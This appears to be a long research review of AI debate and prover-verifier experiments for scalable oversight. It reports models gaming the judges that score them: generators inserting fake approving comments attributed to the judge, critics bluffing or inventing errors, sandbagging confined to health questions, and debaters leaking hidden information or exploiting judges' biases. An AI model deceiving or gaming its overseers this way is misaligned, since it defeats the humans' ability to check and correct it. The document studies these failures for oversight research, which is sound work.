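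This figure is quite uncertain because there was only one run with verified answers, compared with three runs without a critic and four debate runs. The share would have been 37% if that one run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really the higher of the two, but they note that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

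### Why the judge's lasting accuracy matters more

Without a critic, the generator's accuracy peaked and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near the peak. This stability is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer who needs a model as the judge usually has no answers to check against. The developer would see only the rising reward and couldn't tell when to stop training.

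Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

(TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects. Accuracy alone may not show that a judge accepts nearly every answer. If 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts 74 of them and 24 of the wrong ones is 75% accurate, and so is a judge that accepts 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Their Matthews correlation coefficients are 0.08 and 0.38, respectively.

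Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily. The generator learned to write approving comments and attribute them to the judge and an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters remaining after lunch, when each new letter goes on top of the pile. The generator got 128 because it wrongly assumed that the last of the nine letters would always be typed first. The right answer is 704, because that letter might arrive at any point in the afternoon or might already have been typed. The generator also wrote in its solution that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would find the logic clean, and the judge accepted the solution.

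The same thing happens with smaller models and easier problems. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that trained by self-play on school mathematics and judged its own solutions. The share of solutions it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the fake comments didn't take over. In one debate, the generator found a lower limit for a quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out that an equation needing three positive solutions would have only one at that value, and the judge correctly ruled against the generator.

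Part of the difference could be that the generator learns more slowly in a debate. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. It would be useful to compare against a generator trained equally slowly without a critic. But slower learning alone wouldn't obviously explain why debate reached a higher peak.

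The cross-play results are consistent with the accuracy curves. The generator improved against fixed critics until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic improved until about 25%. There was no clear cycling after that. However, each player faced only opponents from slightly earlier or later in training, so the test could have missed a slow cycle. Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy levelled off below the level achieved with verified answers.

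### Limiting what the critic can write

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the generator's accuracy then collapsed.

A critic that always wins leaves the generator with almost nothing to learn from. If the judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, right solutions get clearly higher rewards on average. If the critic pushes these figures down to 4% and 1%, and the eight votes are independent, 72% of right solutions and 92% of wrong ones get no votes at all, so a right solution usually gets exactly the same reward as a wrong one.

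Kenton and colleagues therefore told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words, and penalized it more the further it went over. This kept the game balanced, and all three limits gave similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though the generator's accuracy held up. The drawback of the limit is that some errors are hard to explain in 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

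The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, whereas the generator has to prepare for any possible objection. The critic also has no incentive to be fair. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But its reward was 1 − r whether or not the solution was right, so conceding lowered that reward, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out steps that the generator really had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. A second set of instructions, explicitly to make the strongest case against the solution, led to the same behaviour.

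In a separate experiment with a fixed generator, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, so a lack of mathematical ability wasn't its main limitation. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or its verdicts may have been too hard to change.

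Two attempts to do without the second player failed. The generator learned to hack the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it assessed one, because the judge chose solutions for reasons other than correctness. When the generator had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more steeply. Early debate experiments that allowed draws, or used a critic that didn't learn, worked no better than training without a critic.

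### A weaker judge and one more turn

A judge that can't solve the problems itself has to rely more on the debaters. Kenton and colleagues tested this case by turning off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the generator quickly hacked the weakened judge. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and letting the generator reply to the critique slowed it further. With that rebuttal, the generator was almost as accurate as in the original debates with the stronger judge. The rebuttal had made no difference in those debates, where accuracy had held up without it.

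The arguments were less encouraging. Against the weak judge, the critic mostly made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, often in capital letters. The generator's rebuttals also used capitals and accusations. The extra turn seems to have helped because the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, even though neither player became more honest.

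### Players with instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also told the generator to give a convincing wrong answer. It did so at first, sometimes clumsily; in one solution it remarked that the solution was supposed to be wrong. But training overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy was about as high as with normal instructions, with or without a critic. This is probably because the generator could win more easily by solving a problem correctly than by defending a mistake.

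Instructions to mislead had a more lasting effect on the critic. With the weak judge, a critic told to cause wrong verdicts kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. The reward also encourages this when the generator is right, so the critic had no incentive to stop. The generator still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

This is a fairly mild test, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that follows a misleading instruction doesn't necessarily have a goal of its own. Debate also depends on both players trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could instead cooperate to fool the judge.

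In a LessWrong post, Brown, Kirch and colleagues report that bad behaviour is harder to remove when it is confined to one topic. They first trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to answer every multiple-choice question wrongly. During debate training, they told it to keep answering badly on health questions, about 14% of the total, and to answer normally on everything else. It recovered well on the other topics but much more slowly on health, and longer debates slowed the recovery further.

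The debaters weren't colluding successfully. They agreed less often on health questions than on others, and the judges tended to penalise their attempts to underperform. The main problem was that improvement on other topics no longer carried over to health. When half the training questions were about health, performance on health and other questions recovered at the same rate. Without the instruction to underperform, both recovered quickly whatever the share of health questions. In the DeepMind experiment, the misleading instruction applied to every problem, so training could work on it directly. A model that behaves badly only in rare situations would be harder to correct.

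### Better answers from a failing judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, used a similar game but found that the judge got worse. The same Qwen3 model played both generator and critic on the harder problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions, and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. In the longer version of the game, the generator could reply to the first critique, and the critic then gave a final response.

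With debate, the generator's accuracy rose to a level between the results for a judge without a critic and those for verified answers, as the team had hoped. But after about 50 steps of the longer game, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it was rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it agreed with the solution in its first turn, then attacked it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

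These two results are compatible because the training algorithm compares each solution's reward with the average for other attempts at the same problem. If the critic lowers every score by the same amount, the differences stay the same and the generator can still learn from them. Lower scores become a problem if they make right and wrong solutions hard to tell apart, as happened when the DeepMind critic had no length limit.

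Wells and colleagues treat their results as preliminary. The results come from one random seed, and the team had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. When a second copy of the Qwen model was the judge, debate had no visible advantage, probably because that judge was nearly perfect at the start. The critic still learned to make spurious attacks, but more slowly.

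### Choosing the best of many attempts

Training runs are expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, studied debate without training anything. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. Instead of rewarding the generator for winning, they selected the solutions that did best with the judge. If they rank N solutions from worst to best, the chance that the best of n random draws is the one with rank k is

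(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions and 10 draws, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected, up from 2% with a single draw. The critic can improve in the same way, by selecting the critiques that most lower the judge's score. Gould and colleagues could therefore strengthen each player separately and see what changed.

One study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 28 questions involving programming, visual puzzles, and proofs in Lean. Without a critic, selecting the solutions that a weaker judge preferred made the programming answers less accurate but the puzzle answers more accurate. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy. Adding a rebuttal improved it further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on Lean proofs. Selecting stronger critiques made almost no difference on average.

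Stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming questions, where they contained a specific case that the program would get wrong. One program used a formula for how long a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a star with two points around a centre, the formula gives 6. After a weak critique that also calculated 6 and found no error there, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique gave the value as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true value is 5, so the program was wrong, but the judge was persuaded by a counterexample that was itself incorrect.

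A follow-up comment on the post by Gould and colleagues suggests that much of the benefit comes from averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques. Looking for the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions with rebuttals.

### Why the experiments disagree

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Gould and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Difficult competition maths | Easier competition maths | Programming, puzzles, Lean proofs |
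| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3 30B | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 30B | Mainly Qwen3.6 35B, with a one-word verdict |
| Length of a critique | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words | Up to 768 tokens per turn | One to three paragraphs |
| Last word | Critic, or generator in games with a rebuttal | Critic | Critic, or generator in games with a rebuttal |
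| How the players improve | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection among fixed attempts |

Length limits probably explain much of the difference between the two training experiments. A critique of 768 tokens is roughly 550 words, several times what the DeepMind critic could write, and the critic in the longer game had two turns. The judges also differed. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, their critic began to bluff much like the one in the other experiment. But Wells and colleagues saw the same trend with a strong judge, so a better judge may only delay the problem.

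Kenton and colleagues point instead to how easy the task was. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Easy problems also give the critic an incentive to learn to bluff. If 90% of solutions are right, a critic that attacks only real errors can win at most 10% of its debates.

Results also conflict on whether the critic has to learn. Gould and colleagues found little benefit from strengthening it, while in Kenton and colleagues' early tests, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The results may differ because selection works on each question separately, while training can teach a generator a trick that works on every question, such as faking the judge's approval, and a fixed critic couldn't adapt to it. Kenton and colleagues found that gains in the judge's reward carried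 over to new problems better than gains from verified answers did, which suggests that such tricks generalise easily.

Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, also report that critics that learn are more effective than fixed ones, in a game where bluffing doesn't work. The critic names one requirement that a text or program may have failed, and an external validator checks it. If R is 1 when output a meets requirement c and 0 when it doesn't, then a meets every requirement exactly when

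min over c of R(a, c) = 1

The critic looks for the requirement that gives this minimum, so the validator doesn't have to check every requirement. *RLAC* improved the factual accuracy of text and the correctness of code. These results are good evidence for training the critic, but only where a reliable validator exists.

### Training the prover-estimator game

In the experiments described so far, each debate covered a whole solution in a few turns and used none of the rules that theorists designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026) trained models on questions about long stories using prover-estimator debate, a protocol with such rules. A stronger model replaced the human judge and checked the last subclaim.

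The players exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative strategies instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which work in equilibrium may not be learnable by ordinary training. They also argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but their evidence for this is weak. Both players started as a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, which sometimes failed even to give a valid probability before training. The prover learned only once every five rounds, for at most 100 rounds, so it had at most 20 updates. The estimator also trained to match the checker's labels, whereas in the theoretical protocol the estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's.

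## How the judge's errors change the game

A debater's payoff depends on what the judge ends up believing, whether or not it is true. If the judge makes a predictable mistake, debaters can plan for it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of such mistakes in people.

### When lying becomes the best response

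In the earlier calculation, an honest debater beat a liar 60% of the time. Now suppose the false answer is a popular misconception, which raises its chance of winning by 15 percentage points. The table gives Alice's chance of winning.

| Alice's answer | Bob gives the true answer | Bob gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | 50% | 45% |
| False | 55% | 50% |

Alice gains 5 points by giving the false answer whatever Bob does, and the same goes for Bob. Giving the false answer is therefore the dominant strategy, and the only equilibrium is for both to give it. Each wins half of the debates, as two honest debaters would, so their win rates don't reveal the problem. Any bias of more than 10 points has this effect.

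A bias that either debater can exploit doesn't necessarily make lying the better strategy. Suppose the judge is 15 percentage points more likely to side with a debater who uses jargon. A liar who uses jargon beats a plain-spoken honest debater 55% of the time, but the honest debater can use jargon too. If the effects add up, they cancel, and the honest debater's win rate returns to 60%. In equilibrium, both debaters tell the truth and use jargon. The bigger danger is a bias that favours the false answer itself, or a trick that works better for liars.

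### Judges who couldn't read the text

The early evaluations mostly tested judges who knew less than the debaters. In a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, only the debaters could read the story. More skilled debaters seemed to make judges more accurate, while more skilled consultants made them less accurate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from judges, who did better when the debaters were more persuasive. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added problems in mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Quotations from a hidden story give the judge facts it couldn't otherwise get,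 but without hidden information, debate has to help the judge reason better, which is harder.

### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when debate helps without hidden information, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The baseline had no critic. The proposer still argued for its own answer, which made the baseline fairer than one where a consultant has to defend a wrong answer half of the time.

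They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong" verdicts. The F1 score for each type of verdict is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of those verdicts that are correct and R is the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it. Like the Matthews correlation coefficient, macro-F1 is low for a judge that accepts everything (0.375 if 60% of answers are right).

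| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge did its own check, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
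| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

(The last column covers a sample of correct verdicts. With simpler instructions for the judge, the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points.)

In the three successes, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and hardly any fewer of the right ones. A greater willingness to reject answers can raise macro-F1 by itself, but it doesn't explain these results.

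Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's argument without testing it. Because both conditions failed together, we can't tell whether the failure of either one alone would spoil the result. The sample is also small, with only five pairs of models.

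One critique produced the whole gain, and further speeches added nothing. But the critic was free to agree, both debaters could win, and nobody trained them against the judge. A critic rewarded only when the proposer loses has a reason to bluff, as critics did in debate training.

### People and models with wrong beliefs

In Carro and colleagues' study of unfamiliar technologies, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

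The study had 507 human judges across five experiments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the experiment where single judges answered about the claim they had seen debated, which is consistent with 38 and then 53 of 92 people being correct. This is reasonable evidence that debate helped. The evidence that it helped more than consultancy is weaker, because the debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group and finished only 9 points above it, a final gap that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

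Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. In training, developers could therefore discard the less confident verdicts, though they would have to pay for more debates.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may be due to chance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues think the models already knew most of the facts, so the debaters had little to add.

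The researchers also told some model judges to hold a particular belief. After a debate, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a true belief rose from 91% to 93%, while that of judges with a false one fell from 13% to 8%. Debate seems to have strengthened the beliefs they were given. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief corrected it more often, and their accuracy rose from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret, because a judge that keeps its belief may only be playing the role it was given.

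### Arguments designed to exploit biases

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether debaters could sway people with four rhetorical tricks: anchoring them on early information, making the argument longer, using logical fallacies, and using jargon. The debates were about four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each story had one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a trick. The culprit's accuser used it in half of these versions and the other side used it in the rest, which separated the effect of the trick from the effect of being right.

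Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, a trick moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues had kept only versions that swayed at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the other, so a typical trick would probably do less. But training also selects for tricks that work, over many more attempts.

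A shift of 8.6 points wouldn't quite overturn the 60% advantage for honesty in the example above, but the truth had a much smaller advantage in these stories. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or about 52% overall if the two groups were similar in size. A liar would therefore be ahead if only the liar used a trick. The experiment didn't include debates in which both sides used tricks.

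Liu and colleagues treat the difference between 63% and 41% as an effect of speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, so they were comparing two stories with two others. One pair may have been easier. To separate the two explanations, they would have to run each story in both orders.

Judges resisted the tricks better when they noticed them. Only 88 judges (30%) correctly named the side using a trick, and they ruled for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. Telling judges to focus on physical evidence might help, though better judges may simply have been more likely to notice it.

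Truth may have little natural advantage where people know little about the subject. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had low confidence in their own answers, AI systems persuaded them of true and false claims equally well. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. These conversations had no opposing debater, so they show how much an opponent would have to contribute.

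### Accurate arguments with a hidden purpose

Many different arguments can win the same debate, so a debater can partly choose what else the judge learns. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater correctly argues that it is, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody had asked about the cause.

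They give the debater two objectives. The task objective, Φ, is to win the debate. The hidden objective, Ψ, is the amount of information, in bits, that the judge's view of the debate contains about some other question. The debater maximises the average of

Φ + λΨ

while keeping its chance of winning above a set level. λ is the weight it gives to the hidden objective.

A correct answer can carry extra information. Suppose a program must return any one of several marked entries in a list, and a hidden fact determines whether three quarters of them are in the first half of the list or the second. A program that searches at random will return an entry from the half with more of them 75% of the time. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, the entry's position gives about 0.19 of the 1 bit needed to determine the fact. A program that knew the fact could reveal more by searching one half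 more often, and its answer would still be correct.

Holland and colleagues then analyse the version of doubly-efficient debate in which human answers vary. At each step, Alice reports a probability, and Bob objects if it is too far from his own estimate. Alice also knows a hidden yes-or-no fact. She adds a small amount Δ to each of her estimates if the fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false.

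The protocol has to tolerate small errors because even honest estimates are never exact. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is about 150 times the protocol's sensitivity limit K, Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation gives the answer she is defending. But over T steps, the information she reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the judge's view contains nearly all the information about the fact. Similarly, the bias of a slightly unfair coin becomes clear after roughly 1/Δ² tosses. A larger Δ reveals the fact sooner but makes Bob more likely to object, and Alice loses if he does.

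With K = 1, Δ must stay below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly 6 million steps. That is slow, although debate is meant for very long computations. A debater choosing evidence in ordinary language would also have far more freedom than one that can only adjust probabilities. But Ψ includes any information the judge could extract from the debate, even if a real judge would miss or misread it, so we can't tell from the theorem how much the judge's beliefs would change.

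The proposed remedy lets Bob object to Alice's average error over the last W steps as well as to a single estimate. Averaging exposes a constant bias because honest errors mostly cancel out over many steps. Under the new rule, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, but if her bias is 1/(d√W) or more, she wins at most one time in 150. W has to be above 256 for this to rule out biases that the original rule safely allows. With W = 10,000, Alice has to keep her bias below 1/(100d), which makes the information build up at least 39 times more slowly.

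The judge has to do more work because it must check a window of steps instead of one. Alice could also get around the rule by alternating the direction of her bias. If the fact is true, she adds Δ on odd steps and subtracts it on even ones, and if it is false, she does the reverse. Her errors average about zero, but anyone who knows the pattern can still read the signal. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied, not to keep the debate free of hidden information.

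### Juries and shared errors

Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues proposed in 2026 that diverse juries might make it harder for debaters to exploit a judge's systematic errors. Carro and colleagues tested this theoretical argument with groups of people and groups of models.

If seven judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 87% of the time. But if a shared bias leaves each judge only a 40% chance of being right on some question, the majority is right just 29% of the time. A jury reduces random errors but amplifies a bias that most of its members share, so debaters who can predict the jury have an incentive to look for shared biases.

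In Carro and colleagues' experiments, human judges did best when they voted and their votes were weighted by confidence. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. That is a gain of about 19 points, compared with 16 for single judges, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further.

None of the voting methods significantly improved the accuracy of model judges, and seven models did no better than three. Discussion raised the accuracy of a varied panel of seven models from 58% to 64%, but it didn't help a panel of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In panels of three copies, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. It seems better to collect independent votes than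 to make models agree, at least if they are all copies of one model.

Copies of one model act almost like a single judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the errors of Qwen3 copies on one test had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would mean they always made the same mistakes. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that irrelevant features, such as an apology or the order of the answers, swayed a carefully chosen jury less than they swayed single models, but still had some effect.

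Training against a jury can make matters worse. Chenyu Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, which described a model learning to fool itself about school mathematics, also used a jury of three models from different families that accepted an answer only if all three did. When this jury supplied the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth, larger model that had taken no part in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%, so the answers had become convincing to model judges in general.

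### Stronger judges and answering first

A stronger judge usually makes fewer mistakes, but it still makes some. One of the stronger models in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped. Zhou also showed the wrong answers from the original self-play experiment to a larger, 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. It accepted 57% of them before the training and 77% afterwards.

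The damage depends partly on how often the model in training is wrong. The gap between the share of answers the judge accepts and the share that are right can't exceed the share that are wrong. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, it was right about 20% of the time and the gap reached 74 percentage points. When it could reason at length, it was right 84% of the time and the gap was 9 points. A judge's errors therefore matter most on problems the model can't yet solve, which is where developers most need a reliable judge.

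When told to recompute each answer and reject it if uncertain, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it had been shown. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 1.2%, although the model was the same and could see the same material. Under the earlier instructions, the judge was probably adjusting its working to reach the answer it had been shown.

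If a judge works independently and accepts only matching answers, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. It therefore can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes, which was 7% of the time here. In the strictest version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the proposed answer. Zhou used that version as the reward in further training, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented deception, but the model's own accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

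This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that the judge can match exactly against its own. Zhou tested it on programming problems, using the judge's verdict to select the best of 16 programs. Answering first cut an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate of the success rate from 38 points to 23, but raised a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 59 to 64, because the smaller model's own solutions were mostly wrong. Debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer, so answering first can't replace the critic there. It might still help with the small claims at the end of a debate, which the judge is supposed to be able to settle alone, but Zhou's experiments didn't include debates.

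## Games in which the checker is trained too

In most of the debate experiments the judge stayed fixed, so a model that found a weakness in the judge could exploit it until training ended. In a prover-verifier game, the judge is trained too. A strong model, the prover, is trained to convince a weaker model, the verifier. The verifier learns from labelled examples when to accept the prover's claims.

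### Completeness and soundness

The idea comes from interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. A powerful but untrustworthy prover exchanges messages with a limited verifier, which then accepts or rejects a claim. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, use the standard definition. A protocol is valid if it has two error rates, ε_c and ε_s, that add up to less than 1 and meet these conditions:

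- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, the verifier accepts the honest prover's case with a probability of at least 1 − ε_c.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with a probability of at least 1 − ε_s, whatever prover it faces.

Completeness requires only one prover that can convince the verifier of true claims, while soundness must hold against every prover. The limit on the sum of the two error rates rules out verifiers that ignore their input. A verifier that accepts every claim with probability q rejects true claims at rate 1 − q and accepts false ones at rate q, so its error rates sum to exactly 1.

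The error rates don't have to be tiny, because the verifier can repeat the protocol. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a hand-designed protocol in which an honest prover always succeeds and a cheating one succeeds at most a third of the time. If a prover had to pass five independent runs, a cheater would have at most a 1 in 243 chance of succeeding. Repetition may not help when the verifier is a trained neural network, because an argument that exploits a flaw in the network could work every time.

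### Pointing to a plus sign

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, tested whether networks could learn such a protocol by playing. Each image was a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares containing a small plus sign, and the verifier had to decide whether the plus was a particular colour. The verifier could look at only part of the image. The prover saw all of it and sent a location, which the verifier could ignore.

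The verifier earned reward for answering correctly, and the prover earned reward whenever the verifier answered "yes", even if that was wrong. Their rewards therefore aligned when the true answer was yes and conflicted when it was no. After training, the prover pointed to the plus if it had the right colour, and otherwise to the patch that looked most like one. The verifier checked that patch and answered "yes" only if it contained a plus of the right colour.

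To test the verifier, Anil and colleagues froze it and gave the prover more training, then searched directly for the most convincing message. The verifier still accepted every true "yes" and almost no false ones. They also trained a pair of networks that were both rewarded for the right answer. Against a prover trained to deceive it, that verifier accepted every "no" image. (The paper's text and the columns of its tables call this a precision of zero, which is impossible for a verifier that accepts the true cases. The captions of the tables give the figure as specificity, the share of "no" cases rejected.)

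This is one of the clearest cases of an adversary exposing a flaw that cooperative training misses. Two cooperating networks can learn a code, such as pointing to the top corner for "no", so that the verifier never has to look for a plus. It would be perfectly accurate during training, but anyone who knew the code could fool it.

### Why the verifier should commit first

Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differed in who chose a strategy first and when the players saw the image. The eight fall into four groups:

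| Order of choices | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the image | The protocol is always complete and sound |
| Both choose at once, before seeing the image | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover commits first, and both choose before seeing the image | The prover sends useless messages |
| Verifier chooses after seeing the image | The verifier's strategy is just the right answer to that image |

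Suppose the players choose their strategies simultaneously, the prover always points to the same corner, and the verifier guesses without using the location. This is a Nash equilibrium, although both networks may be capable of much more. The prover can't gain by pointing somewhere better because the verifier ignores the location, and the verifier can't gain by using the location because it never changes.

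It isn't a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader, because the verifier could commit to looking where the prover points and accepting only a plus of the right colour. The prover's best response would be to point to one whenever there was one, and the verifier would always be right.

A prover that has to commit first does best by revealing nothing. Its loss is −log(p), where p is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If half of the correct answers are "yes" and the messages are useless, a verifier with no other information gives "yes" a probability of 50% each time, so the prover's loss is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier give "yes" a probability of 90% when it is correct and 10% when it is not, the prover's average loss rises to 1.20. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

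In their experiments, they looked for a Nash equilibrium by updating the networks in turn, because working out how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier takes a lot of computation. A Nash equilibrium may be one of the bad ones, so they needed the tests with a frozen verifier.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Three years later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried the idea on language models and school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They wanted solutions that people could check easily. Training only for right answers made the solutions long and eventually almost unreadable, and people with 45 seconds to judge each one made nearly twice as many errors as before the training, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

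One round of the game has four steps:

1. The researchers train a small verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, written by the original prover and the provers from earlier rounds.
2. The prover starts again from its original weights. For each problem, it receives instructions to be either helpful or sneaky.
3. In the helpful role, it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong ones that the verifier rates highly.
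4. The new solutions join the next verifier's training data, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution set the problem up correctly but gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, then did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and got 75.

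The verifier can reject a correct solution that it can't follow, as long as it accepts some correct solution to each problem and no wrong ones. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that the verifier, a weaker model, can follow. Kirchner and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits first and the players can use any strategy, an equilibrium has exactly these properties. As with the other equilibrium theorems, training may not reach such an equilibrium.

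The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as a model trained only for right answers. Across nearly 16,000 judgements, people judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, so the game raised accuracy while preserving legibility. Sneaky solutions also seemed to become harder for people to catch in a pilot with ten people, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result.

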